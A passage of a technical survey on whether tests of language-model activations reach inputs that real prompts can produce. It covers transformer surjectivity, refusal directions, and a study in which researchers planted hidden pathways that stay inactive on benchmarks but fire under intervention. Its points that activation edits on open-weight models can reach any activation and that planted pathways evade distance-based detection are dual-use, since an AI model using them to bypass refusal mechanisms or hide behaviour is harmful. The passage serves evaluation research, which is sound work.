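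The answer also depends on what counts as an input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a common type of transformer can produce every possible output vector if the user may choose the input embeddings freely, without restricting them to real tokens. Each block computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where the normalisation $\mathrm{LN}$ keeps the input to $f$ bounded, and so keeps its output bounded too. To reach a target $y$, we need an $x$ with

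$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right side always stays within a fixed distance of $y$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind has a fixed point, which is the required input. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the result doesn't directly apply to prompts. It does mean that someone who can feed vectors into the model in place of tokens can produce any activation.

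### When unreachable points matter

A failure at a point no prompt can reach may be harmless if users can only write prompts. It matters if someone can edit activations, as anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can. It also matters to developers who steer or cap activations in a deployed model. Their model always runs with these edits, so the test points should come from prompts run with the edits switched on.

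A passing test also provides little evidence about the activations that users will cause if nearly all the sampled points are far from anything a prompt produces. For example, a harm classifier could flag every vector sampled at random from a box and still miss the harmful prompts whose activations lie in that box.

Whether the model can produce the sampled activations matters less for the refusal cones if the claim is only that removing any direction changes the model's behaviour, because the guarantee is then about the intervention. It matters more if researchers conclude that the model uses those directions to refuse. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular intervention methods move activations away from their natural distribution. The paper calls this shift harmless if it doesn't affect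 later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

Staying close to real activations doesn't solve this problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but interventions could activate them. They tested whether distance to the nearest natural activation could identify which interventions produced the expected answer through a hidden pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, and never above 0.62 on any task. The interventions that used a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than the others.

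A better test forced the units in later layers back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the model's decision this removed. It scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges. In the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

Because Liu and Chen planted these pathways, the scores don't show how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, after the researchers barred that method from using the directions that normally carry the answer.

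Inputs can also change activations along some directions found by intervention. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds steering vectors from activations that prompts produce, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) represents a prompt's effect as an intervention on activations.

### Sampling from the inputs

Another approach is to sample inputs and estimate which outcomes they can reach. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GENCTRL*, do this for dialogues with generative models. They choose a distribution over user inputs, run the model, and sort each result into one of $K$ categories, such as toxic and non-toxic, or ten levels of formality. With

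$$N \ge \max\left(K,\; \frac{\ln(K/\beta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}\right)$$

independent runs, every category with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ will appear in the sample, with confidence $1-\beta$. The second term is the zero-failure bound with $\beta$ divided among the categories. For two categories, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, it requires 368 runs.

The method doesn't require access to the model's internals or assumptions about smoothness. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for text at different levels of formality. They used 204 dialogues from each of 61 opening prompts. After five examples and five turns of dialogue, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range of formality, while SmolLM3-3B could reach only 57% of it.

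The theorem in Cheng and colleagues' paper shows only that a target missing from the sample has probability below $\varepsilon$. A user who searches for such a target may still find it, although they write that it is unreachable with high confidence. They also warn that a guarantee doesn't transfer if the input distribution, the way of measuring the outcome, or the opening prompts change.

Their experiments measured outputs, but the same bound would work for activations. Researchers could sort prompts into three categories by whether the activation lies outside the region, lies inside it and passes, or lies inside it and fails. Testing 408 prompts would then reveal any category with a probability of at least 1%. If no failures appeared, fewer than 1% of prompts would lead to a failure inside the region. This wouldn't establish $V \le 1\%$ for the region itself, because if only 2% of prompts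 produce activations inside it, almost half of those could still fail.

A detailed map of the reachable activations is infeasible because $N$ must be at least $K$, the number of categories, and splitting each of 4,096 coordinates in half already makes $K = 2^{4096}$.
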